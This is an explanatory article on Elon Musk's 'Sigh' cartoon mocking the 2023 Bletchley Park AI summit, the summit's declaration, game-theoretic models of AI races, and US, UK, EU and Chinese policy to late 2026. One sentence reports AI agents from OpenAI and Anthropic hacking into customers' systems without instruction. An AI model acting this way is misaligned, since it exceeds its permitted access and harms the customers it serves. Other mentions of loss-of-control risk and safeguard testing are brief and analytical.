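# Elon Musk's cartoon about the 2023 Bletchley Park AI summit

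## What Musk posted on 2 November 2023 and how it spread

On 2 November 2023 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, posted a cartoon on X, the social network he owned, with the caption "Sigh". In the cartoon, the UK, the US, Europe and China each warn aloud that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humankind while privately thinking about developing it first. Musk posted it on the second and last day of the AI Safety Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on AI risk that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park, near London. He was a guest at the summit, and that evening he joined Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, on stage in London and thanked him for convening it.

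Musk had been warning for nearly a decade that AI could threaten human survival (Henshall, 2023, *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*, Time). He had helped found OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and left it in 2018. Earlier in 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, and in July he had announced his own AI company, xAI.

### The summit and the Bletchley Declaration

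Sunak wanted governments and leading AI companies to agree on the dangers of AI and start working on them together. Akin Gump's *U.K. Global AI Safety Summit Is the First of Its Kind* (2023) describes two days of discussion on how to manage the risks from the newest AI. *On the UK Summit*, an online commentary from shortly after the event, lists five objectives that Matt Clifford, from the prime minister's office, had set out in September. One was a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI, the summit's name for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The others were a continuing process of international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, areas where countries could work on safety jointly, and a showcase of the good that safe AI could do.

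About 100 guests from governments, technology companies and civic groups attended. They included Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology. Joe Biden and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, did not attend. Photographers took pictures of Musk at Bletchley Park on the first day, one of which accompanies Meyer's *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer* (2023). At the closing press conference on the second day, Sunak spoke of Musk "attending and participating yesterday", as Ebrahimi reported for The National in *Elon Musk warns of a future where 'no job is needed'*. So Musk may well have posted the cartoon from somewhere other than the conference room.

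The summit's best-known product is the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risk and cooperation that 28 countries and the EU endorsed on the first day. It is also the closest thing to an official version of the warnings in the cartoon. The declaration opens by saying that "Artificial Intelligence (AI) presents enormous global opportunities" and does not discuss frontier AI until the fourth paragraph, which describes two risks. People might misuse the models on purpose, or the models might act in ways their makers did not intend, which the declaration calls "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories added that these risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what such models can do, and they were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The strongest sentence in the document reads, "There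 is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

The signatories' promises were modest by comparison. They resolved to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop policies in each country to address them. They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They recognised that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and they did not commit to stopping or slowing AI development. They mentioned that investment in the technology was accelerating, but wrote nothing about rivalry between countries or about who might build the most capable systems first.

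Kanjun, a participant from an AI company, described widespread agreement at the summit on the need for global coordination, in an account that *On the UK Summit* reproduces in full. But some attendees doubted that coordination would work, and argued for building more capable models "because opponents won't stop". This is roughly what the four powers in the cartoon think but don't say. Kanjun thought it a bad argument and did not identify the people who made it, so they may have represented companies rather than governments.

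Two further agreements were more practical. Leading companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to let governments test their models for dangers to society and national security. The UK and the US each announced an AI safety institute, a government body to do such testing. Sunak said the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, Associated Press). A week later Cuéllar (2023), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, called the summit "a major diplomatic breakthrough" but granted that it had not come close to solving every problem.

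Others were less satisfied, but they criticised the agreement's contents or the guest list, while Musk's cartoon attacked the governments' motives. The campaign group Control AI objected that the declaration left out the risk of human extinction, which Sunak had discussed plainly before. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, joined trade unions and others in signing a letter that called the summit a lost opportunity and objected that big technology companies had dominated it.

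### What the picture shows and who drew it

The fullest press description of the cartoon is one sentence in The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit*, an article republished from the Financial Times. It says that the UK, the US, Europe and China seem to be "verbalising the risks" that AI poses to people, while secretly thinking about wanting to build it before anyone else does. In the Guardian the same day, Stacey and Milmo (2023) opened their report, *World powers sign joint declaration warning AI poses 'catastrophic' risk*, with the same four powers agreeing that AI could be catastrophic for humanity. They also saw signs of a contest between the US and the UK, though over who would lead in writing the rules.

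Other reporters explained what the cartoon meant and said little about how it looked. Griffin (2023), in the Independent's *Elon Musk mocks politicians at AI summit ahead of interview*, wrote that Musk appeared to suspect the attendees of ulterior motives, and that the cartoon suggested they "were really concerned about building the technology for themselves". Ebrahimi took it to mean that the leaders cared about being first to develop AI and not really about safety. Henshall wrote that it mocked politicians "professing to take risks from AI seriously". The New European's *Sunak's toadying interview with Elon Musk* explained it with the professional wrestling term "kayfabe", the pretence that staged fights are real: the summit was the show, and behind it each nation was racing to develop AI faster than the others.

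As The Irish Times describes it, the drawing shows only a spoken warning about AI and an unspoken ambition to have it first. Griffin, Ebrahimi and the New European columnist went further and took the warning to be insincere. The contrast between speech and thought makes that reading easy to reach, and Musk's "Sigh" does not count against it. But a government can believe that AI is dangerous and still want to have it first. Saying that a government has this ambition is a weaker accusation than saying its warning is insincere, and the difference affects whether the accusation is fair.

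These journalists wrote that Musk posted, tweeted or shared the cartoon, and none credited him with drawing it. They did not name the artist or any newspaper or website that had published it before he used it. *On the UK Summit* mentions the post and its "sigh" but gives no credit either. These reports therefore leave open who drew the cartoon and where it was first published. They also leave the exact wording of the speech and thought bubbles open, because the press paraphrased the text instead of transcribing it. Any version in quotation marks would need checking against the image.

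### When he posted it

Nearly everyone who reported the post placed it on the afternoon or evening of 2 November, before the interview. Griffin's article, timed at 16:26 GMT, describes the post as already up, "after two days of discussions". Henshall and Ebrahimi both placed it hours before the conversation with Sunak. A headline repeated throughout Sky News' *Rishi Sunak wanted to impress Elon Musk as he giggled along* (2023) also has Musk criticising the conference "hours before Sunak meeting". The New European columnist wrote "shortly before", which is vaguer but compatible.

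The post's ID number gives a more precise time, because X encodes the time of posting in it. Dividing the number by 2 to the power of 22 and dropping the remainder gives the milliseconds since a fixed instant in November 2010. Henshall's article embeds a post by Musk just after introducing the cartoon and the interview, and that post's number corresponds to 16:02 GMT on 2 November 2023. The post is presumably the cartoon, since Henshall discusses no other Musk post from that day. If so, Griffin's report appeared about 24 minutes later.

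The exception is The Irish Times, which says Musk posted the cartoon "several hours in advance of the summit". Read literally, that would put the post before the first session on 1 November, when there was not yet a declaration to react to. An error is much more likely. The article's headline says Musk told the "AI safety summit" that jobs will become obsolete, and a caption places the summit in London. He made the remark at Lancaster House in London, after the summit had closed at Bletchley Park. The writer or an editor seems to have used "the summit" to mean the interview as well, in which case the article agrees with the other accounts.

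Musk posted his cartoon about the summit when the meeting was nearly over. The declaration had been public for a day, and he had attended at least part of the proceedings.

### How the press told it

Only Griffin built a news story around the post, and even that headline ends with "ahead of interview". The other articles treated the cartoon as a detail in a story about the evening. Henshall mentioned it in the second paragraph, as the reason the conversation "could have been tense". Ebrahimi and the Irish Times put it much further down, after Musk's prediction that nobody will need a job. The New European columnist used it to show how badly Sunak had misjudged the occasion, since he was visibly delighted to meet Musk even though Musk had just publicly insulted him and his summit.

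The post made news because a star guest had been rude to the host a few hours before they were to appear together. Reporters paid little attention to the accusation itself. Griffin came closest to testing it, observing that the governments at the summit had voiced concern about major risks to their citizens but had largely opposed stopping development, preferring to regulate and restrict how it could proceed. That fairly describes the public position of most of them, and it is consistent with the cartoon's suspicion but doesn't confirm it. None of these reporters compared the four powers' warnings with their spending or their industrial plans.

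*On the UK Summit*, a commentary by a close follower of AI policy, lists the post under the heading "Some Are Not Easily Impressed" and replies, "Well, sure. One step at a time." It accepts the post's point about motives but doesn't consider it much of an objection to a first meeting. It calls the summit a success overall, mainly because governments had promised two more, in South Korea and France.

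The reports give no figures for the cartoon's views, likes or reposts on X, so only its spread through the press is known.

### The same evening at Lancaster House

Sunak closed the summit and went back to London to interview Musk at Lancaster House, a government mansion near Buckingham Palace. The Irish Times reported that the conversation lasted 40 minutes, while Ebrahimi put it at 50. It was not broadcast live, but viewers could watch it later on X. At the press conference beforehand, a journalist asked Sunak whether he was worried about what Musk might say. Sunak did not answer directly, but said that Musk had spoken about AI for a long time and that he was delighted to have had him there.

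The cartoon did not come up on stage, according to The New European. Henshall found the atmosphere amiable, with Musk and Sunak thanking each other. Musk's remarks about the summit were almost the opposite of what he had posted. He told Sunak, "I'm glad to see at this point that people are taking safety seriously," and predicted that the conference would "go down in history as being very important".

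Musk also supported regulation, within limits. When Sunak asked what he thought of the government's initiative, Musk joked that "it will be annoying, that’s true", but he supported it because "having a referee is a good thing". According to Ebrahimi, he added that every sports game has one. Sunak had made a similar case to the BBC before the summit's second day, saying that AI companies could not be left to "mark their own homework". Musk also told Sunak that he disagreed with less than 1% of regulations.

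Critics of Sunak's decision to invite China included Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, who wrote in a letter that she was "deeply disturbed" by it. Musk called the decision "essential". He said that China was willing to take part in AI safety and that "we should thank China for attending", as Fortune (2023) reported. He said the exercise was "pointless" without China's participation, because the Chinese "would just jump into the lead and exceed us all".

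That last remark expresses the cartoon's view more politely. Musk assumed that countries were competing to build the most capable AI, and he thought a safety agreement would be worthless if a main competitor stayed outside it. Someone who believes this has good reason both to mock the competitors and to want a referee, so his praise and mockery are more compatible than they seem. His remark about people taking safety seriously is harder to reconcile with the cartoon. If he thought the four powers' warnings were a pretence, he was flattering his host, but if he thought only that they wanted to be first as well as safe, he could say both things honestly. The cartoon's one-word caption is not enough to show which he meant.

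Britain was open about its AI ambitions, whatever the other three governments were keeping to themselves. Sunak asked how other places could acquire Silicon Valley's appetite for risk, and Musk replied by naming San Francisco and Greater London as the "two leading locations on Earth" for AI. The Independent's *Sunak risked looking like a doofus* considered the compliment a very good return on Sunak's investment in Musk.

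Most reviewers were hard on Sunak as an interviewer. Before the event, AI experts had called the plan "undemocratic" and "depressing" (PoliticsHome, *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"*). *Sunak's softball interview with Elon Musk was embarrassing to watch* (New Statesman, 2023), an eyewitness account from the back rows, where the press sat and could not ask questions, called the result "fawning". Labour, then in opposition, suggested that Sunak was angling for a job after Downing Street (Stacey, 2023, *Labour accuses Sunak of angling for a post-No 10 job*). The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* called interviewing Musk a "silly decision" but the summit itself "a very good idea" that Sunak's team had on the whole executed very well.

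## Whether warning about AI while trying to build it first is hypocrisy

A government would be a hypocrite about AI if it claimed a concern it did not hold, or if it demanded restraint from others while secretly exempting itself. The ambition to build AI first, shown in Musk's cartoon, proves neither, so the accusation needs further argument, and there is a fairly good one.

### The accusation at its strongest

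On the day Musk posted the cartoon, Will Knight reported in WIRED that the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration were warning of catastrophe but that none of them proposed slowing AI development. This is the main evidence for the charge of hypocrisy. The Guardian described the powers as "jostling for position". Either report would support the accusation of kayfabe that The New European columnist found in the cartoon.

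The idea of slowing down was also familiar enough for a summit to consider. A month earlier, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) mentioned people who hoped to use the meeting to get the major powers and the leading technology companies to slow down and coordinate. The governments almost certainly knew of the idea after that year's open letter, but they left it out.

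A critic making this accusation might argue that anyone who believed AI could cause a catastrophe would at least propose a slower pace, since a proposal is easy to make even if others are likely to refuse. No government proposed one, so the critic would conclude that governments either did not believe the warning or believed it much less than their language suggested.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, makes a similar point against four company leaders, including Musk, who say that AI endangers humanity and that the race leaves them no choice. She asks what exactly would prevent a mutual pause if the four decided together that they wanted one, and whether none of them has the Chinese leader's phone number. Her challenge is even harder for governments to answer, because they have diplomats and can contact him directly.

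### What the governments said openly

The pro-innovation language of the Bletchley Declaration was public, and so was Britain's spending, although the thought bubbles in the cartoon imply a secret. On the summit's first day, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, announced £300 million for a cluster of public AI computers, according to *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* by UKRI, the country's research funding agency. That was three times the sum in the spring budget.

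The money would help to build two supercomputers, giving researchers more than 30 times the capacity of Britain's largest public AI computing tools. The UK government said in a press release that researchers would use them to test the safety of advanced models and to make advances in drug discovery and clean energy. It also said that it had tripled the money "to further boost UK AI capabilities". The machines would therefore serve both the concern about safety in Britain's speech bubble and the ambition in its thought bubble. After the summit, the government told the UK Parliament that the event had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety".

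Knight's observation helps defend the governments against one charge of hypocrisy, that they demanded restraint from others while exempting themselves. The signatories asked no country to slow down. They did assign companies building frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, but a company can test its models and still build them as fast as it can.

This argument has limits. Leading the world on AI safety is different from having the most capable AI first, and £300 million of public computers would be a modest investment in having it first. The spending is also not evidence about the US, Europe or China. Nor does being open about an ambition make a warning sincere. A minister could announce a supercomputer on television without believing the declaration's passage on catastrophe.

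### Why a frightened state might race anyway

The accusation of hypocrisy is too quick, because a government's beliefs about the danger of AI do not by themselves determine what it would do. The signatories wrote of a "potential" for catastrophic harm, and a government could sincerely say that while believing the chance was a few per cent. How it should respond to a risk of that size depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

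A small example shows how. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. A catastrophe would lower each state's payoff by 100. Each state that races adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which lowers both states' expected payoffs by 3. If only one state races, it gains 8 from being first and the other loses 8. If both race, neither gets ahead, so these gains and losses cancel. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

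| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −11, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −11 | −6, −6 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −6 by racing and −11 by holding back. A therefore races either way, and so does B, by the same reasoning. They end up with −6 each when they could both have had 0, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both states are sincere about the danger. Each counts it in full and would rather neither raced than both did.

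Enough danger would change the result. Suppose each racer adds *r* percentage points of risk instead of 3. Against a restrained rival, racing yields 8 − *r* and holding back yields 0. Against a racing rival, racing yields −2*r* and holding back yields −8 − *r*. Racing is better by 8 − *r* in both cases, so it is the worse choice once each racer adds more than 8 points. At 9 points, for example, a state that raced alone would finish at −1 instead of 0.

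An observer who sees a state racing can therefore infer something about its fears, though less than the cartoon suggests. If the state is calculating this way, it believes its own racing adds less than 8 percentage points of risk. It might put the figure at 7, and so believe that two racers together create a 14% chance of catastrophe. A state that privately put the risk at zero would also race, so an observer can't tell the two apart from racing alone.

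Kanjun Qiu described attendees who wanted to keep scaling up because their opponents wouldn't stop, which is something like this argument. She objected that any world with advanced technology and no global coordination is dangerous, so solving coordination "is not optional". In the example, the attendees were right that holding back alone is worse than racing (−11 against −6), but Qiu was right that −6 is a bad outcome to settle for, and she was objecting to treating the table as fixed.

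### What research on AI races adds

Ten years before Bletchley, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, which runs from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

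Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Trimming safety a little raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and the greater the enmity, the more winning matters to it. But if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* with *n* teams, it has made its own AI more dangerous. These effects balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), where *e* is the enmity, and teams choose complete safety if μ is at least *en*. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If the enmity is halved, both choose complete safety. With five teams, full enmity and the same μ, the chance of disaster is 80%.

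This supports the main point of the two-state example, since every team here skimps on safety despite knowing the danger exactly and giving disaster the lowest possible value. It also highlights hostility, which is only implicit in the example's number 8. Two governments that could accept each other's success would have much less reason to race, however dangerous they thought AI was.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation in the cartoon. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% chance that the winner causes a catastrophe, which can be far worse than losing. For equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and the lower of the two uncertainty settings plotted, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad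 as a safe win is good. It will pause while its rival races only if a catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between these thresholds, each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and otherwise both race.

The two-state example has no such middle zone because it assumes that each racer adds a separate danger. Suppose instead that one racer creates the whole risk and a second adds nothing. If B is racing, the catastrophe is equally likely whatever A does, so A should race to avoid falling behind. Even if the risk is 50 points, racing gives A −50 and holding back gives it −58. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the general point that a shared catastrophe cancels out of competitors' comparisons, so the fear of coming second decides whether they race. Mutual restraint can still hold above 8 points in this version, but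 only if each state is confident that the other will hold back. The 8-point limit is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because even very frightened states might go on racing if they don't trust each other.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern when two companies can adjust their speed at any time. Only racing is stable at low risk, only pacing is stable at high risk, and either can persist at intermediate risk. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the US and China. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also describes high-risk conditions in which each company would stop if and only if its rival stopped.

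Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, deny that racing is rational even in the basic case. They set out the prisoner's dilemma but reject it as a description of the real choice. They argue that people overestimate the prize and underestimate the dangers, and that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. The last argument would change the result of the example, which treats B's choice as independent of A's. If B copied A, A would get 0 by holding back and −6 by racing, so it would hold back. A government that accepted this would have a much weaker excuse for racing, though its mistake would still be one of judgement.

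The example also has two equally strong states making a single choice, whereas the real contest has more participants, some of them ahead, who can watch each other and change course. It allows no middle option, such as continuing with more caution, and assumes that both governments agree about the danger. It also assumes that AI's only benefit is beating a rival, which the signatories at Bletchley would have rejected. If racing also gave each state benefits worth 7 from better medicine and growth, a mutual race would be worth 1 to each, and both would prefer it to mutual restraint.

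Governments do not build most frontier AI themselves, so a minister may sincerely warn of catastrophe while companies in the same country race to build it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories and finds that when one slows down, the others also slow, but by less. Under the model's assumed numbers, the labs take 18 months to get through the most dangerous stretch of development when they race, and 69 months under a common rule.

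### What a first agreement is worth if it stops nobody

In *On the UK Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz answers the cartoon with "One step at a time", a reply that doesn't require a first agreement to restrain anyone. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) stresses that it was unusual for China, the EU and the US to sign anything together when they agreed on so little else. The Blavatnik School of Government commentary compares AI with the early internet, whose designers had no such conversation and built it without security in mind.

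Critics thought the summit made very little progress. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* dismissed the outcome as "commonplace platitudes", and ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* complained that there were few steps towards regulation and that countries continued to diverge.

Who is right depends on which game the powers were playing. If it was the prisoner's dilemma in the table, a shared statement of concern changes nothing, because both states already knew that mutual racing was bad and raced anyway. If it was the version in which each would stop if it trusted the other, learning that a rival is worried too could do a lot to build that trust. But signing required so little that a government that didn't believe the warning could have signed just as readily. Roussel and colleagues take the signatories at their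 word, which Musk declined to do, when they count the declaration among their signs that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising.

Mowshowitz's defence is stronger if the step leads to further steps. Regular meetings and government bodies that can test models give states a way to learn what others are building, which any serious limit on AI would require.

### Telling insincerity from a failure to coordinate

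Honest and dishonest governments can both race, so racing alone is not evidence that a government's warnings are insincere. Concealment can be evidence, depending on what the government hides. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing itself is likely to promote secrecy, and even a sincere state in a race has good reason to hide how capable its systems are. Better evidence of pretence would be a private assessment that dismissed the risks the government was announcing in public, or a hidden programme that broke a rule it was urging on others.

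Secrecy about capabilities does damage whatever the motive. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest systems for a while, since a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite result. In the two-team case above, letting both teams see each other's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from one half to two thirds. But the teams in that case have no agreement to protect, and Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can get in the way of making one. The best-documented concealment at Bletchley concerned cooperation. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* reports that Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice-minister, sat in on the closed leaders' meetings on the second day, which nobody publicly acknowledged at the time.

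Refusing a mutual limit that each side could check would be more telling than refusing one-sided restraint, which the table predicts. A state that really believes in the 3 points gains 6 when both stop, so it should be willing to give up as many as 6 points for inspections that make stopping safe. A state that believes the risk is zero gains nothing from the deal and has no reason to give up anything for it.

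Even then there are innocent explanations. Suppose both race and A expects to win the 8 with probability *p* and to lose 8 otherwise. Racing is worth 16*p* − 14 to A, which is positive if A is more than 87.5% sure of winning, so a very confident leader could refuse the limit while sincerely fearing a catastrophe. Inspection may also cost too much. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a verified pause between the US and China in which development stops but computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheat could catch up. With the paper's illustrative numbers, both countries have reason to keep the pause for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

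The test is hard to apply to recent diplomacy. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported an agreement to talk in September 2026. About a week later, the US president was turning down calls for cooperation, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to keep humans in charge of major military AI decisions, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how this would work. None of these events shows either side accepting or refusing a limit that the other could verify.

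No government at Bletchley refused such a limit either, because the declaration didn't contain one. The accusers can fairly reply that somebody could have suggested one. Mowshowitz told the attendees in Qiu's account that anyone who presses on because others won't stop is one of those others, and asked whether they had tried being willing to stop if everyone else did. In the example, a state risks very little by offering to stop on the condition that its rival also stops and lets it check. If the rival refuses, the state can keep racing and end up at −6, where it was already heading.

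## What the US, UK, EU and China did after the summit

Over the next three years, the four powers in Musk's cartoon kept most of the promises they had made at Bletchley Park, but few of those promises would have slowed AI development. They tested new models and supported research on the risks. They also planned large computing centres and sought investors, and the US tried to keep the best chips out of China. By December 2026, no two of them had announced a limit on frontier AI that each could verify the other was following.

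### Testing and shared science

In April 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes agreed to work together. Late that year they reported on joint pre-release tests of two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They tested how far each model could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development. The companies gave access voluntarily, and neither institute had the power to block a release. By December 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models, and it reported that its experts had found ways past the safeguards of every system they attacked.

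Work of this kind is some evidence that a government means its warnings, since it costs money and can embarrass companies the government would like to please. But it doesn't restrain anyone, and it left out the most important rivalry, between the US and China. When the US hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in November 2024, the UK and the EU were members and China was not, so the network didn't let the US or China see what was happening in the other's laboratories.

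China did take part in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that the UK commissioned at Bletchley and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated experts to its advisory panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio's team reported in the first edition that experts disagree widely about whether people could lose control of AI. Some think it implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention. A minister who read the report carefully could therefore settle in good faith on almost any probability of losing control, and the case for racing depends heavily on that probability.

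### The later summits

The governments also kept their promise to meet again. All four powers endorsed the main text at the first summit and at the latest, but at least one of them did not at each of the two in between.

| Summit | Text | US | UK | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
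| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Seoul summit came closest to setting a shared limit. Sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below it. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

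The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. Its signatories gave priority to wider access to AI, innovation, jobs and sustainability, with safety as one item in a list of desirable qualities. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64 signatories, including China and the EU but not the US or the UK. The US and the UK had nearly opposite complaints. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. A British government spokesperson objected that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

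A year later in New Delhi, 86 countries and two international organisations signed a declaration with no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). ThePrint (2026) lists the US, the UK, China and the EU among the endorsers. The signatories still wanted AI to be secure, but described security as "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". At Bletchley they had presented safety as a way to avoid catastrophe, and in New Delhi they also used it to promote AI. The Council of the EU's draft for delegations, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), opens with the idea that humanity should share AI's benefits. India's public broadcaster summed up the consensus as one on using AI for "economic growth and social good" (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption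 of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

Fortune (2026) judged the week big on investment and thinner on binding commitments. The same was true of Paris, where Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. This was only a partial shift from Bletchley, where the declaration also began with AI's opportunities and was not binding. But the Bletchley declaration did mention the possibility of catastrophe, and the US signed it, then refused to sign a milder text fifteen months later.

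### Britain's missing law

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Critics could reasonably see the new name as a gesture towards Washington. But the institute continued to address the fears Britain had voiced at Bletchley, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

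Britain's record is weaker on legislation. Before the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, and after it won, the new government repeated the plan in the King's Speech. It had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. The delay could mean that the government took the risk seriously but feared that companies would go elsewhere, or that it had never cared much about the risk.

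Britain did not race very consistently either. In August 2024 the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the previous government had announced, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. Matt Clifford, who had set out the objectives for the Bletchley summit, then wrote an action plan that the government adopted in January 2025, with a target of increasing public AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. In June 2025 ministers revived the Edinburgh supercomputer with up to £750 million. Clifford wanted Britain to be an "AI maker" and not an "AI taker", which is close to the ambition in the cartoon's thought bubble, though he stated it publicly. Even a twentyfold increase in capacity would not let the British state compete to build the most capable AI first.

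### The United States from Biden to Trump

Joe Biden's administration fits the cartoon best, though it was open about both the dangers of AI and its wish to lead. Two days before the Bletchley summit, Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they were training very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any model was known to have used at the time. It did not limit what a company could build. Two weeks before the order, the administration had tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China, and in October 2024 Biden instructed the national security agencies to help preserve America's lead.

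Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own, which made it US policy to sustain "global AI dominance", and that July the White House called its AI strategy *Winning the Race*. The American safety institute also lost "safety" from its name in June 2025, when the commerce department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It continued to test models, including Chinese ones.

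By September 2026 Trump was under pressure to do more. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their AI agents hacking into customers' systems without being told to. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development. Trump had signed an order in June asking developers to let the government review their most advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, but compliance was voluntary. Attempts at a bipartisan law had stalled in the Senate. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium or heavy regulation, saying "we'll lose the race to China".

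Trump has also argued that winning the AI race would help to address the technology's risks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Someone who believed that would see no conflict between the cartoon's speech and thought bubbles. The argument holds only if the winner is more careful than its rivals and has time to be careful after winning. Trump did not explain why either would be true, and a rival a few months behind would leave the winner little time.

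In November he softened his tone but kept his priorities in the same order. Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not put the US in "a deep second position" behind China. Ten days later he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, quotes him as adding that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two statements are compatible if the guardrails are weak enough. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) points out that he named no rule he wanted to add or withdraw, at least in the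 excerpts reporters circulated.

The US has meanwhile demanded considerable restraint from China. Days before the APEC summit, the commerce department issued a rule that would require data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence to supply advanced AI chips to customers in those countries. Business Standard says the rule aims to cut off Chinese access to computing power abroad. Slowing a rival while speeding up at home is a double standard, but it does not meet the definition of hypocrisy used here because the US has claimed its exemption openly.

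### Europe's rules and its gigafactories

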